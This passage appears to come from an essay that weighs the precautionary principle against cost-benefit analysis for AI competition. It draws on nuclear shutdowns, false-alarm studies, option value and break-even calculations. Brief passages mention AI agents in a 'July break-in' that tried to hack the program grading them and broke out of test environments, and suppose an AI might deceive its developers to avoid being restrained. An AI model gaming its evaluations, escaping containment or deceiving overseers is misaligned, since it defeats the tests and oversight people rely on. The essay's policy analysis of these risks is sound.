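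Yet people who use the principle rarely feel stuck. Sunstein says this is because they notice only some of the risks. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, describes two of the habits he blames. One is loss aversion, which means that people mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain, so a new danger seems more important than a missed benefit. The other is an unfounded belief that natural things are safer than new technology, even though tobacco is natural.

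Loss aversion has less predictable effects in AI competition, because advocates of restraint warn of losing control while advocates of racing warn of losing the lead. An official may be most averse to whichever loss colleagues mention most often.

One reply to Sunstein is to apply strong precaution only to credible catastrophes, as Gardiner does. This works well for many environmental questions, because usually only one side of the choice could be catastrophic. Banning a pesticide, for example, may raise food prices but is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It helps less with AI, because racing and restraint both have at least fairly credible catastrophic worst cases.

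In the same book, Sunstein kept a form of precaution, proposing an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potentially catastrophic risks whose probabilities nobody can assign. Under this principle, regulators should allow a large margin of safety but choose the cheapest measures that achieve it. For AI competition, this would mean guarding against both loss of control and dominance by a rival. The principle doesn't determine how much protection against one risk to give up for more protection against the other.

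### Precautions that create new risks

John Graham and Jonathan Wiener developed a more practical form of the same objection in 1995. They pointed out that efforts to reduce a target risk can create countervailing risks. Stern and Wiener later applied this idea to the invasion of Iraq.

Regulators can sometimes reduce one risk without increasing another. Meat producers have used nitrites for centuries to prevent botulism, a rare but often fatal form of food poisoning. In the 1970s, scientists found that nitrites can form cancer-causing chemicals in the body. A ban would have reduced the risk of cancer but increased the risk of botulism. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture required producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the harmful reaction. Hansen and Tickner report in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that within a year after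 monitoring began, nearly all bacon was free of measurable amounts of the cancer-causing chemicals, and the meat was still safe from botulism. Governments may likewise find measures that reduce both dangers from AI, such as inspections that reveal unsafe work as well as cheating.

Japan's response to the March 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident went much worse. Within 14 months, Japan had stopped producing nuclear power, which had supplied more than 30% of its electricity. Power companies switched to imported fossil fuels and raised their prices. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, estimated how many people died as a result.

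They used the fact that electricity prices rose much more in some regions than in others. The Tokyo region had got 28% of its electricity from nuclear power, and its prices rose by 38% between January 2011 and December 2014. Okinawa had no nuclear power, and its prices rose by 14%. The government allowed price increases only to reflect companies' costs, so demand was unlikely to explain the differences.

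Neidell and colleagues then analysed monthly data from Japan's 21 largest cities between 2007 and 2014. When the price of electricity rose by 10%, households used about 3% less after a delay of one to two months. Most Japanese homes use electricity for heating, and higher prices made freezing weather deadlier. They estimated that higher prices caused 1,280 deaths in the 21 cities from 2011 to 2014. These cities hold 28% of the population, so the national total would be more than 4,500 if people elsewhere responded in the same way.

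Neidell and colleagues concluded that the shutdown contributed to more deaths than the accident. They attributed 1,232 deaths to the evacuation and cited a projection of 130 eventual deaths from radiation. The total, 1,362, is slightly more than the 1,280 deaths they linked to the shutdown in 21 cities, so their conclusion depends on extending that estimate to the rest of the country.

A deeper problem with the comparison is that closing the other reactors could only prevent another accident, not undo the first. Judging the shutdown requires estimating how likely another accident was and how many people it would have killed, which the study does not do. The abstract of a later version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (2021), kept the finding about deaths in cold weather but dropped the comparison with the accident.

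Still, there is strong evidence from more than one study that the precaution killed people. The Japanese government also ran campaigns asking people to save electricity. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) compared regions with different savings targets and found that the campaigns increased deaths, particularly on very hot days, mainly because people used less air conditioning. The University of Chicago's energy policy institute gives the paper's estimate as 7,710 premature deaths a year from 2011 to 2015, more than six times the yearly national toll implied by the study of prices. But a government can close reactors without encouraging elderly people to turn off their air conditioning. Many of these deaths therefore resulted from how Japan handled the shortage, and the shutdown did not make them inevitable.

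Germany's nuclear phase-out is a better test of whether a precaution was worth its cost. Germany closed roughly half of its nuclear capacity after Fukushima. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019) used hourly data from power plants to estimate what would have happened without the phase-out. As reported in the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*, they found that it cost about $12.2 billion a year and brought benefits of at most $2 billion, mostly from avoided accidents and nuclear waste.

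This calculation includes the future accidents that the Japanese study left out. Its weak point is the estimated chance of a rare disaster, the kind of number that defenders of precaution distrust. However, the benefit of avoiding accidents would have to be at least six times as large as estimated for the phase-out to break even.

These studies show that a precaution can do more harm than people expect. The harm is easy to overlook because nobody can identify who died as a result of high electricity prices. But the studies all concern one technology and the aftermath of one accident, so they cannot show how often precautions backfire.

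### How many alarms were false?

Hansen and Tickner looked at a much wider range of cases for the European Environment Agency in 2013. They searched the literature and interviewed experts to find alleged false alarms, in which regulators had supposedly taken precautions against a danger that did not exist. They found 88, most of them from a few books and articles that criticise regulation.

A case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had acted to reduce the risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", defined as 67% or more, that the activity did not pose the risk they suspected. Only four of the 88 cases qualified. About a third turned out to be real dangers, including acid rain, which damaged some American mountain forests. In another third, such as the health effects of mobile phones, the evidence was still unsettled. The rest included alarms on which regulators never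 acted, such as the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism.

The four false alarms were a feared return of a corn disease, a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, officials' reluctance to allow food irradiation, and a vaccination campaign against swine flu. The swine flu alarm began in 1976, when twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country at a cost of $135 million, but the epidemic never came. About 40 million people received the vaccine, and the campaign caused some deaths.

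The fear was reasonable at the time. Flu pandemics had killed about 70,000 Americans in 1957 and 33,000 in 1968, and vaccination had come too late both times. But one adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. The committee never properly discussed this idea, partly because some members thought distribution would take too long.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their review is good evidence that critics' lists exaggerate, but weaker evidence that needless precautions are rare. The 88 cases are ones critics complained about, not a random sample of regulations, so four out of 88 is not an error rate. The definition makes false alarms hard to find, because a case stays unsettled if nobody can prove that something is safe, even if the precaution was needless. By then, the International Agency for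 Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. The definition also leaves out expensive rules against real but tiny dangers.

Under this definition, an AI slowdown would almost never count as a false alarm, because researchers would have to show with high confidence that systems nobody had built would have been safe.

In a 2005 comparison of European and American regulation, James Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues listed nearly 3,000 risks to health, safety and the environment and drew 100 at random to avoid hand-picking cases. They then judged which side regulated each risk more strictly in every year from 1970 to 2004. On average they found no significant difference, though Europe became modestly more precautionary after about 1990. This is good evidence against the common belief that Europeans are generally cautious and Americans are not. The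 comparison measured only how strict the rules were, so it can't show whether the stricter ones did any good.

### Peterson's proof of incoherence

The philosopher Martin Peterson made a more abstract objection in 2006. He argued that nobody can coherently use the precautionary principle to choose between actions, because it contradicts other conditions that a sensible decision-maker should accept. In plain words, the stronger of his two proofs has four conditions:

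1. *Precaution.* If two options could lead to equally terrible outcomes, and one is sufficiently more likely to do so, choose the other. This applies only if neither chance is negligible.
2. *Trade-offs.* A better chance of a very good outcome, instead of a merely good one, can exactly make up for some increase in the chance of a terrible one.
3. *Dominance.* Never prefer an option to another that does at least as well in every state.
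4. *Ordering.* Rank all the options consistently, with none left out.

Suppose that a company can release an AI model now or test it for six more months. The chance of a catastrophe is 3% if it releases the model now and 1% if it waits, but an early release is also more likely to bring great benefits. By the second condition, the extra benefits could be just large enough to make the two options equally good. By the first condition, waiting is strictly better, because 3% is well above 1%. Both cannot be true. (The percentages are invented, and Peterson's proof uses only rough judgements such as "not very likely".)

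Peterson thought the other three conditions were reasonable, so he rejected the first. In his view, precaution can still guide what people believe about a danger or how they reach a decision, but not which action they choose.

Boyer-Kassem replies that the proof assumes people can list the possible outcomes, whereas many defenders of precaution care most about surprises, such as the discovery that chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans were destroying the ozone layer. Boyer-Kassem also argues that the trade-off condition begs the question, because it simply denies the precautionary view that some outcomes are too terrible for ordinary benefits to make up for.

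Finally, Peterson's version of precaution considers only the most likely terrible outcome of each option. Boyer-Kassem imagines two ways to repair a leaking nuclear plant. To put numbers on the example, suppose plan Y kills the repair team in one situation, which has a 20% chance, and plan X kills the team in six other situations, each with an 8% chance. Peterson's condition favors plan X because 8% is lower than 20%, but no sensible defender of precaution would choose it, since its total chance of killing the team is 48%.

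Stewart rebuilt the proof to meet these replies. The new trade-off condition requires only that, for one pair of options, people may choose the one more likely to end in catastrophe. The two options needn't be equally good, or even comparable. Stewart also drops dominance and ordering, and compares the total chance of each catastrophe, which seems to avoid the problem with the nuclear plant. As for surprises, Stewart doubts that anyone can usefully apply the principle without a rough idea of the outcomes.

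In this form the contradiction is almost obvious, because precaution forbids people to accept a sufficiently higher chance of the same catastrophe, while the trade-off condition allows it in at least one case. The proof therefore shows what defenders of precaution have to believe more than it refutes precaution. They must either reject every such trade, even if a small increase in danger would cure most diseases, or accept some trades and have a rule for deciding which.

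Peterson's other proof, which Stewart also extends, addresses a simpler mistake. Suppose that one policy has a 9% chance of killing a million people and a 1% chance of causing extinction, while another has those probabilities reversed. A rule based only on the total chance of catastrophe treats the policies as equal, because both totals are 10%, but the first policy is clearly better. Anyone who wants to minimise the chance of catastrophe, as Bostrom does, has to define catastrophe as a single kind of disaster or say how much worse one disaster is than another.

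Stewart suggests applying trade-offs first and precaution second. A government starts with a range of plausible probabilities and keeps only the policies that have the highest expected value under at least one of them. It then uses maximin over probabilities to choose among those policies. In the earlier example with a range of probabilities, racing has the highest expected value at one end of the range and agreed pacing at the other. Stopping alone is never best, so the government discards it, then picks pacing over racing as before.

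The order of the steps can matter. Suppose a fourth policy were worth 55 for certain. Maximin over probabilities would choose it, because 55 is more than pacing's minimum of 52.75. Stewart's rule would discard it at the first step, because at every probability in the range either racing or pacing is worth at least 56.6. A cautious government might reasonably regret losing a policy that is never far from the best and has no bad outcome. Bartha and DesRoches's rule, which avoids catastrophe before considering benefits, would suit such a government better.

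The philosopher Mariam Thalos argues in *There is no core to precaution* that precaution consists of many separate practices, each suited to a different stage of dealing with a danger, from noticing it to resolving it. If so, no single rule can capture precaution, and ranking versions of the principle from weak to strong makes little sense. Her view fits AI safety work quite well, since testing a model, monitoring its use and keeping the ability to shut it down are all precautions, and none is a stronger version of another. But a government with a limited budget still has to decide how much of each to pay for, and whether to slow AI development in the meantime.

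### Does international law already require precaution against AI?

Druzin and colleagues argue that states have a legal duty to regulate the risk of extinction from AI, even without a new treaty. They contend that precaution has become a general principle of international law, which has spread from the environment to public health and can now cover dangerous technologies. They think the threat from AI meets Rio's standard of serious or irreversible damage because so many AI experts are worried about it. They also connect the principle to the right to life, which nearly all states recognise and which obliges them to protect people as well as not to kill them. Human rights law is also practical to use because courts and monitoring bodies already exist to hear complaints.

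The rulings they discuss point in different directions:

| Ruling | What it decided | Effect on the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Law of the Sea tribunal, 2001 | Ireland and Britain had to share information about the risks of a nuclear fuel plant | Supports a duty to cooperate |
| World Trade Organization panel, 2006 | No international court had yet authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle | Weakens it |
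| European Court of Human Rights, 2009 | Romania violated people's rights by failing to assess industrial risks seriously | Supports a duty to investigate |
| International Court of Justice, 2010 | A precautionary approach in a river treaty did not reverse the burden of proof | Weakens the strong version |
| Law of the Sea tribunal, 2011 | States had to act on plausible signs of harm from seabed contractors they sponsored | Supports a duty to act |

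Druzin and colleagues would go further and require AI developers to prove that their systems are safe, since developers should understand the dangers best. They admit that this interpretation of the principle does not have enough international support.

The argument for the precautionary principle is most convincing when the principle permits states to take precautions but does not require them to. In a 2001 dispute over asbestos, trade judges ruled that a government may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion if it comes from qualified and respected sources. A country that restricted dangerous AI products could use the same defence against a complaint that it was blocking trade.

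A binding duty would be harder to establish and might achieve little in AI competition. A state could claim to meet it with modest tests and reporting rules. No court could make the United States or China slow down against its will, and either government might claim that getting ahead of a dangerous rival protects its citizens' right to life.

### Does precaution hold back AI?

Opponents of AI regulation have argued against the precautionary principle for years. Druzin and colleagues quote Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin, who wrote in 2019 that applying it to AI would limit innovation and slow economic and social progress. John McGinnis argues that the benefits of AI are certain and substantial, while experts do not agree that it threatens human existence. He would postpone any regulation aimed at preventing extinction until regulators know more.

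The benefits are real, and many people can die when a precaution takes away something useful, as happened in Japan. But McGinnis assumes that regulators will learn what they need in time to act on it. Island states faced a similar argument about climate change in 1991, and Vanuatu's ambassador to the United Nations replied, "The proof, we fear, will kill us." Amodei's change of mind about slowing down also suggests that waiting made more sense when models were weaker.

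Druzin and colleagues reply that the Rio version asks only for cost-effective measures, not for measures whose benefits outweigh their costs. A measure is cost-effective if no cheaper one gives the same protection. This answers the charge that precaution ignores cost, but it doesn't address the harder question of how much protection to seek. The cheapest way to achieve a very high level of safety could still delay medical progress by years.

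Ethics Unwrapped doubts that the precautionary principle can settle the matter for either side. Nobody can tell whether AI's harms would be worse than going without its benefits, because there is so little agreement on the facts, and the principle does not supply them. The project still thinks it wise to anticipate damage instead of waiting to repair it, a position close to the Rio version of the principle.

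### Where the comparison with pollution fails

When one AI developer slows down, its rivals may work faster because they have a chance to overtake it. Pollutants do not react to regulation in this way, although the factories that make a chemical may move abroad if one country limits it.

In 2023, many American AI companies gave the Biden administration voluntary assurances about safety. Ethics Unwrapped wrote that these had largely disappeared, especially after the Chinese company DeepSeek announced a powerful model in early 2025. The timing fits the theory that competition undermines restraint. But President Trump had also just returned to office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI, so it is hard to say how much competition mattered.

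Pollution also adds up in a way that the danger from AI doesn't. If one country cuts its emissions by 100 tonnes and factories elsewhere emit 30 tonnes more as a result, global emissions still fall by 70 tonnes. With AI, a single reckless developer can cause the whole disaster, so caution by the others may do little to reduce the risk. Their caution lowers the risk slightly in the moratorium model of Roussel and colleagues, but makes no difference in other models.

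AI systems are also harder to test than chemicals. A chemical has the same effect on a laboratory animal whether or not anyone is watching, but the agents in the July break-in tried to hack the program that was grading them. A developer therefore has to show that a good test result is genuine, which makes the Wingspread demand for proof of safety much harder to meet.

Environmental regulators have been able to learn from their mistakes, such as underestimating the danger of asbestos and overestimating that of swine flu. Regulators can learn from smaller AI accidents in the same way, but nobody would be left to learn from one that caused human extinction.

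In both environmental and AI policy, stopping one risky activity can lead people to replace it with another. When Japan shut down its nuclear plants, it burned more fossil fuel because people still needed electricity. If only the careful AI companies stopped, their customers would probably turn to less careful ones.

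## Precautionary rules that weigh costs and keep options open

A government that takes the objections to precaution seriously can still be cautious. It can apply the same test to every precaution as to the danger it targets, or give something up to keep a decision open until it knows more. It can also calculate how much a precaution must achieve to justify its cost, and prepare society to recover from failures.

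### Steel's proportionality test

Critics say that a strong precautionary principle forbids its own precautions. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel responds to this objection by requiring anyone who uses the principle to specify three things: how bad the harm must be, how much evidence of it is needed, and what people should do in response. Steel calls the completed statement a version of the principle. One version is that the government should ban any activity that could possibly cause irreversible harm. A milder one is that if there is some scientific evidence of such harm, people should switch to an alternative where feasible.

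A precaution must meet two conditions, *consistency* and *efficiency*, which together make up *proportionality*. Consistency means that the version of the precautionary principle used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. For example, if no version can consistently recommend the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the principle cannot justify that invasion. Efficiency means that a government should prefer the less costly of the consistent precautions. Steel also rejects versions that let scientific uncertainty lead to paralysis or endless delay.

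A minimum standard of evidence, such as Hopster's, does not solve the problem by itself, because the dangers of the precaution may meet the standard too. AI competition is a case like this. If loss of control and lasting rival dominance both count as harms, the result depends on how much evidence a threat needs:

| Evidence required | Racing | Agreed pacing | Stopping alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plausible mechanism | Fails: could lead to loss of control | Fails: a cheating rival could become dominant | Fails: a racing rival could become dominant |
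| A plausible mechanism, plus early stages already seen in AI | Fails: could lead to loss of control | Passes | Fails if less careful developers take the lead |
| A full catastrophe of the same kind in the past | No threat qualifies | No threat qualifies | No threat qualifies |

The lowest standard rules out every policy, the paralysis Steel wants to avoid. The highest makes uncertainty a reason to do nothing. Under the middle standard, only loss of control qualifies as a threat, because AI agents have broken out of test environments but no country has yet used AI to gain lasting power over another. Agreed pacing passes because the remaining danger of losing control comes from building AI, not from agreeing to build it more slowly.

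Governments can then use efficiency to choose among forms of pacing. If a six-month slowdown protects people as well as a two-year one, they should choose six months. But someone has to decide how much protection is enough, because otherwise the least burdensome agreement will always be one that does almost nothing.

The verdict on pacing could also change quickly. If a country used a short lead in AI to switch off another's air defences, people would have seen an early stage of dominance, and pacing might fail the test as well. Negotiators could respond by adding good inspections and keeping the slowdown shorter than the lead, so that cheating might no longer be a plausible route to dominance. The test is probably most useful for giving supporters of a precaution a reason to fix its dangers instead of denying them.

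An advocate of racing might try to justify it as a precaution by counting only foreign domination as a harm. The philosopher Per Sandin has defended a similar move. He argues that when a doctor prescribes antibiotics before surgery, the context is the danger of infection, so the possible spread of resistant bacteria does not count against calling the prescription a precaution. Steel replies that there is no good reason to disregard a plausible and serious harm from the action being considered. That reply applies equally to people who defend racing without mentioning loss of control and to people who defend pacing without mentioning China.

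A more serious weakness is that a policy either passes or fails the consistency test, regardless of the size of the risks. Suppose an agreement cuts the risk of extinction from 10% to 2% but creates a 0.5% risk of permanent foreign dictatorship. If both dangers meet the standard of evidence, the agreement fails, even though most people would think it made the world much safer. A government can accept it only by comparing the sizes of the two risks.

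### Paying to keep a choice open

Sunstein's 2006 article *Irreversible and Catastrophic* proposed the principle that when regulators know little about how likely or how large an irreversible harm is, they should be willing to pay for the option of preventing it later. He took the idea from economics, where Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher had studied in 1974 whether to develop a wild area that could be developed later but, once developed, could not be restored. They showed that even someone who isn't risk-averse should count the loss of this choice as a cost of developing now.

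The same reasoning applies to an AI system that nobody could recall. In an invented example, the system has a 90% chance of being controllable, and a year of research would reveal whether it is. Waiting would reduce the benefits from 100 to 90.

| Decision | If controllable | If uncontrollable | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 100 | −500 | 40 |
| Never build | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait a year, then build whatever the research finds | 90 | −500 | 31 |
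| Wait a year, then build only if the system is controllable | 90 | 0 | 81 |

Waiting a year and then using the research results is worth 81, about twice as much as building now. Someone who compares only building now with never building will miss this option and build now. The difference between the last two rows, 50, is the *option value*, the value of being able to act on the research. Waiting a year and ignoring the results is worse than building now.

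Waiting is better than building now as long as the research would identify more than 18% of uncontrollable systems. If it would identify half of them, waiting is worth 56.

A rival may build the AI system during the year of research, whereas a wild valley stays wild while its owner decides what to do. Suppose that whoever builds first ends the contest, and that a rival's controllable system is worth 0 to the government that waited. Being overtaken then has an expected value of −50, because the rival's system may be uncontrollable too. If *r* is the chance of being overtaken, waiting is worth 81 − 131*r*, which is more than 40 only while *r* is below about 31%. That limit falls to about 19% if a rival's controllable system is worth −100, and to about 15% if it is worth 0 but the research catches only half of the uncontrollable systems.

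Waiting preserves a choice only if the rival also waits or is too far behind to catch up in time. Under agreed pacing with reliable inspections, *r* is small, and the principle supports waiting. Stopping alone for longer than one's lead gives up the choice. Racing is right if the rival is close behind, will not wait, and would probably build a controllable system.

A pause shorter than the lead can still be worthwhile. A delay that loses 2 points but catches one uncontrollable system in ten is worth 43.2, slightly more than building now. This advantage disappears if the chance of being overtaken is above about 3%.

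Delay can also cause irreversible losses, such as a lost lead or deaths that an earlier cure would have prevented. Sunstein recognised that precautions can cause such losses, so irreversibility alone is not enough to choose between racing and restraint. The choice also depends on which loss is larger and which one people could still prevent after learning more.

### Option value and Amodei's plan

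The three steps of Amodei's plan fare very differently under this test. Embedded evaluators are the easiest to defend because they add to what people know with little delay. They would examine the training process as well as finished models, so they might catch problems that a final test misses. Amodei points to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. A company can take this step even if its rivals refuse. The main danger is that giving more people access makes secrets more likely to leak, which would shorten the lead.

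Coordination among companies in democratic countries removes the danger that one of them will overtake another during a pause, but not the danger that a Chinese company will overtake them all. The option value of coordination therefore lasts only as long as the lead over China, which may be much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei wants.

Global coordination would keep the choice open longest, but it is also the hardest step. Amodei doesn't think the steps have to happen strictly in order, which makes sense because evaluators who learn to check American laboratories are developing methods that governments would need to check each other's. Early work on inspections is therefore useful even if nobody has decided to slow down. Barnett and Scher make a similar argument for their off switch.

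Some proposals from late 2026 would make a slowdown depend on a measurement, such as a limit on the speed of self-improvement or a cap on pretraining loss. These triggers are meant to avoid slowing development before it is necessary. They work only if the warning comes early enough for people to respond. Suppose that a dangerous ability doubles every four months, that evaluators need two months to confirm a measurement, and that governments need another six to enforce a slowdown. Evaluators must then start eight months before the ability reaches the dangerous level, when it is at a quarter of that level. If self-improving AI shortened the doubling time to two months, they would have to start at a sixteenth of that level.

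Nobody knows what level of capability is dangerous, so any trigger involves guesswork. A poor measure makes this worse. For example, a trigger based on pretraining loss could miss capability gains from reinforcement learning. Anthropic avoids this problem by waiting 14 days before it uses any new frontier model to build other models. The option value of this wait depends on how many serious faults evaluators can find in that time.

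### How much a slowdown would have to achieve

Calculating option value still requires a probability that the system is uncontrollable. *Break-even analysis* instead calculates how large an unknown number would have to be for a policy to be worth its cost. *Circular A-4* (2023), guidance for American regulators from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, recommends this method when important numbers are missing.

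Its example is a pollution rule that costs $200 million a year and prevents deaths worth $190 million. Pollution also makes 100,000 people miss an average of two days of work or school each year, but nobody knows how many of those days the rule would save or what each is worth. The rule would break even if it prevented all of the absences and each day was worth $50, half of them at $100, or a tenth of them at $500. Officials can then judge whether any such combination is believable.

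For a catastrophe, OMB suggests working out how much a rule would need to reduce the probability. The simplest formula is:

break-even reduction in probability = cost of the policy ÷ loss from the catastrophe

Suppose that agreed pacing costs Americans $500 billion in lost income. OMB says agencies typically value preventing one death at $10 million to $12 million in 2022 prices. At $11 million each, the deaths of all 340 million Americans would be a loss of $3,740 trillion. Pacing would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of extinction by about 0.013 percentage points, or 1 in 7,500. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, so pacing would need to remove only about 3.5% of that risk.

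This calculation leaves out rival dominance. If pacing makes dominance more likely, the reduction in extinction risk has to make up for that as well. The next table gives the reduction needed, in percentage points, for different beliefs about dominance:

| How bad dominance is compared with extinction | Pacing adds no risk of dominance | Pacing adds 1 point | Pacing adds 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
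| One tenth as bad | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| Half as bad | 0.01 | 0.51 | 2.51 |
| Equally bad | 0.01 | 1.01 | 5.01 |

The $500 billion cost hardly affects the results, since even $5 trillion would add only about 0.12 points to each entry. The results depend mainly on how much extra risk of dominance people would accept to make extinction less likely. Pacing does well if inspections keep the added risk low, or if people would far rather live under a dominant rival than die. Stopping unilaterally probably belongs in the right-hand column, and it also reduces the risk of extinction less because rivals keep building. If dominance is half as bad as extinction, stopping unilaterally would have to reduce the risk of extinction by 2.51 points, which is more than six times the superforecasters' entire estimate and most of the AI experts' median of 3%. If no plausible policy could achieve the required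 reduction, the analysis would favour racing.

Break-even analysis does not show whether a policy would achieve the reduction. No experiment could detect a change of 1 in 7,500 in the chance of extinction, so supporters of almost any safety measure could say that theirs passes. Agencies derive the $11 million figure from what people will pay to avoid small risks, and OMB warns that it doesn't apply to very large changes in a person's risk. The figure also leaves out everyone who would have been born later. The method is most useful for showing what each side has to believe.

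### Why American regulators use cost-benefit analysis

OMB did not adopt a precautionary principle in the 2023 revision. It called worst-case analyses "of limited use" for studying uncertainty because they do not show how likely the various possible outcomes are. It preferred averages and ranges, but where scientists knew too little to estimate these, agencies could describe several plausible scenarios without assigning probabilities. It also suggested looking for "switch points", the values at which a different policy becomes best. One example is the 3.6% chance of losing control at which racing stopped being worthwhile in the first expected-value example.

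Phillips-Robins (2022), writing from outside the government, argued more fully for preferring this method to precaution. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* proposes adding guidance on catastrophes to the circular. It rejects the precautionary principle for extreme risks because the principle lacks a sound theoretical basis and doesn't give officials a definite answer, and because cost-benefit analysis is too well established to replace.

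Part of the theoretical objection is that people can't rationally refuse to assign probabilities. Suppose someone will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if people lose control of AI, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if they don't. They pay $1.20 and are certain to get back only $1. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and people can avoid one by keeping their probabilities consistent. The usual reply is that a sensible person can refuse to bet, but Phillips-Robins answers that officials can't refuse to choose a policy.

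That is true, but consistent numbers can still be badly wrong. Phillips-Robins shares some of this worry and would require agencies to explain their reasons in detail, in words, whenever a calculation depends on tiny probabilities of enormous losses.

Officials often leave catastrophes out of the calculation. Phillips-Robins found no public regulatory assessment, as of 2022, that tried to put a value on controlling misaligned AI, preventing bioterrorism or limiting pandemics. One proposal was that each relevant agency send the White House a yearly plan listing the catastrophic risks in its field, with experts' estimates and ideas for reducing them. This would help put loss of control on an agency's agenda. But the circular applies only to formal regulations, so it would not cover a presidential decision to race or a pacing agreement with China.

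The 2023 revision of Circular A-4 applied to newly proposed rules from March 2024 until OMB rescinded it in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* and *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis* (2025). Both versions rely on cost-benefit analysis, so the reversal was not a turn towards precaution. The 2003 version suggests that agencies consider deferring a decision when they lack data, though it recognises that delay has costs.

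If officials postpone a rule on AI while companies keep building, they can still adopt the rule later, but it may no longer prevent the harm. OMB warned in 2023 that postponing a regulation may be especially costly if the harm is irreversible. Arrow and Fisher's argument supports delaying whichever step people can't take back, and a regulation is usually easier to reverse than the release of an AI system that can copy itself.

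### Resilience and the first failure

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor would avoid much of this calculation by choosing policies that help, or at least do no harm, whether AI turns out to be an ordinary technology or something far more dangerous. A government following this advice lists the competing forecasts, rules out measures that would do serious damage if any one of them were true, and adopts the rest. Reporting AI incidents easily meets this standard, as does helping the people who defend computer networks to use AI.

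A long unilateral halt fails because it would give up great benefits if AI is an ordinary technology, and racing fails if AI is hard to control. It is less clear whether agreed pacing fails. A few months of extra testing would do little harm under either forecast, but Narayanan and Kapoor oppose policies that keep advanced AI in the hands of a few developers, partly because a failure at one of them could then affect everyone. Their objection would apply to a pacing agreement that shut out smaller competitors.

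The main objection to resilience is that it works only if people survive the first serious failure. Suppose better defences turn half of all survivable serious failures into minor ones and have no effect on the rest. They would prevent 45% of serious failures if nine in ten are survivable, but only 5% if one in ten is. In both cases, the risk of extinction would stay the same.

Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that small failures will probably come first. They expect AI to change society over decades because organisations adopt new technology slowly, which would leave time to learn from accidents. The July break-in fits their account so far, since people survived it easily and many companies took safety more seriously afterwards. But an AI system able to deceive its developers might avoid the small failures that would lead them to restrain it. Self-improvement could also shorten the time between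 the first warning and a fatal failure. How much to rely on resilience therefore depends on how fast AI is advancing, and pacing would give defenders more time.

Resilience is more reliable against a rival. A country with secure power grids and computer networks loses less if the other side gets ahead, so signing an agreement is less dangerous. In the earlier two-player example, inspections raised a betrayed government's payoff from 20 to 28, but a maximin player still raced because racing guaranteed 30. If better defences add 4 points for a government whose rival has cheated and gained a lead, but only 1 point in an even race, restraint guarantees 32 and racing guarantees 31. A maximin player would then keep to the agreement.
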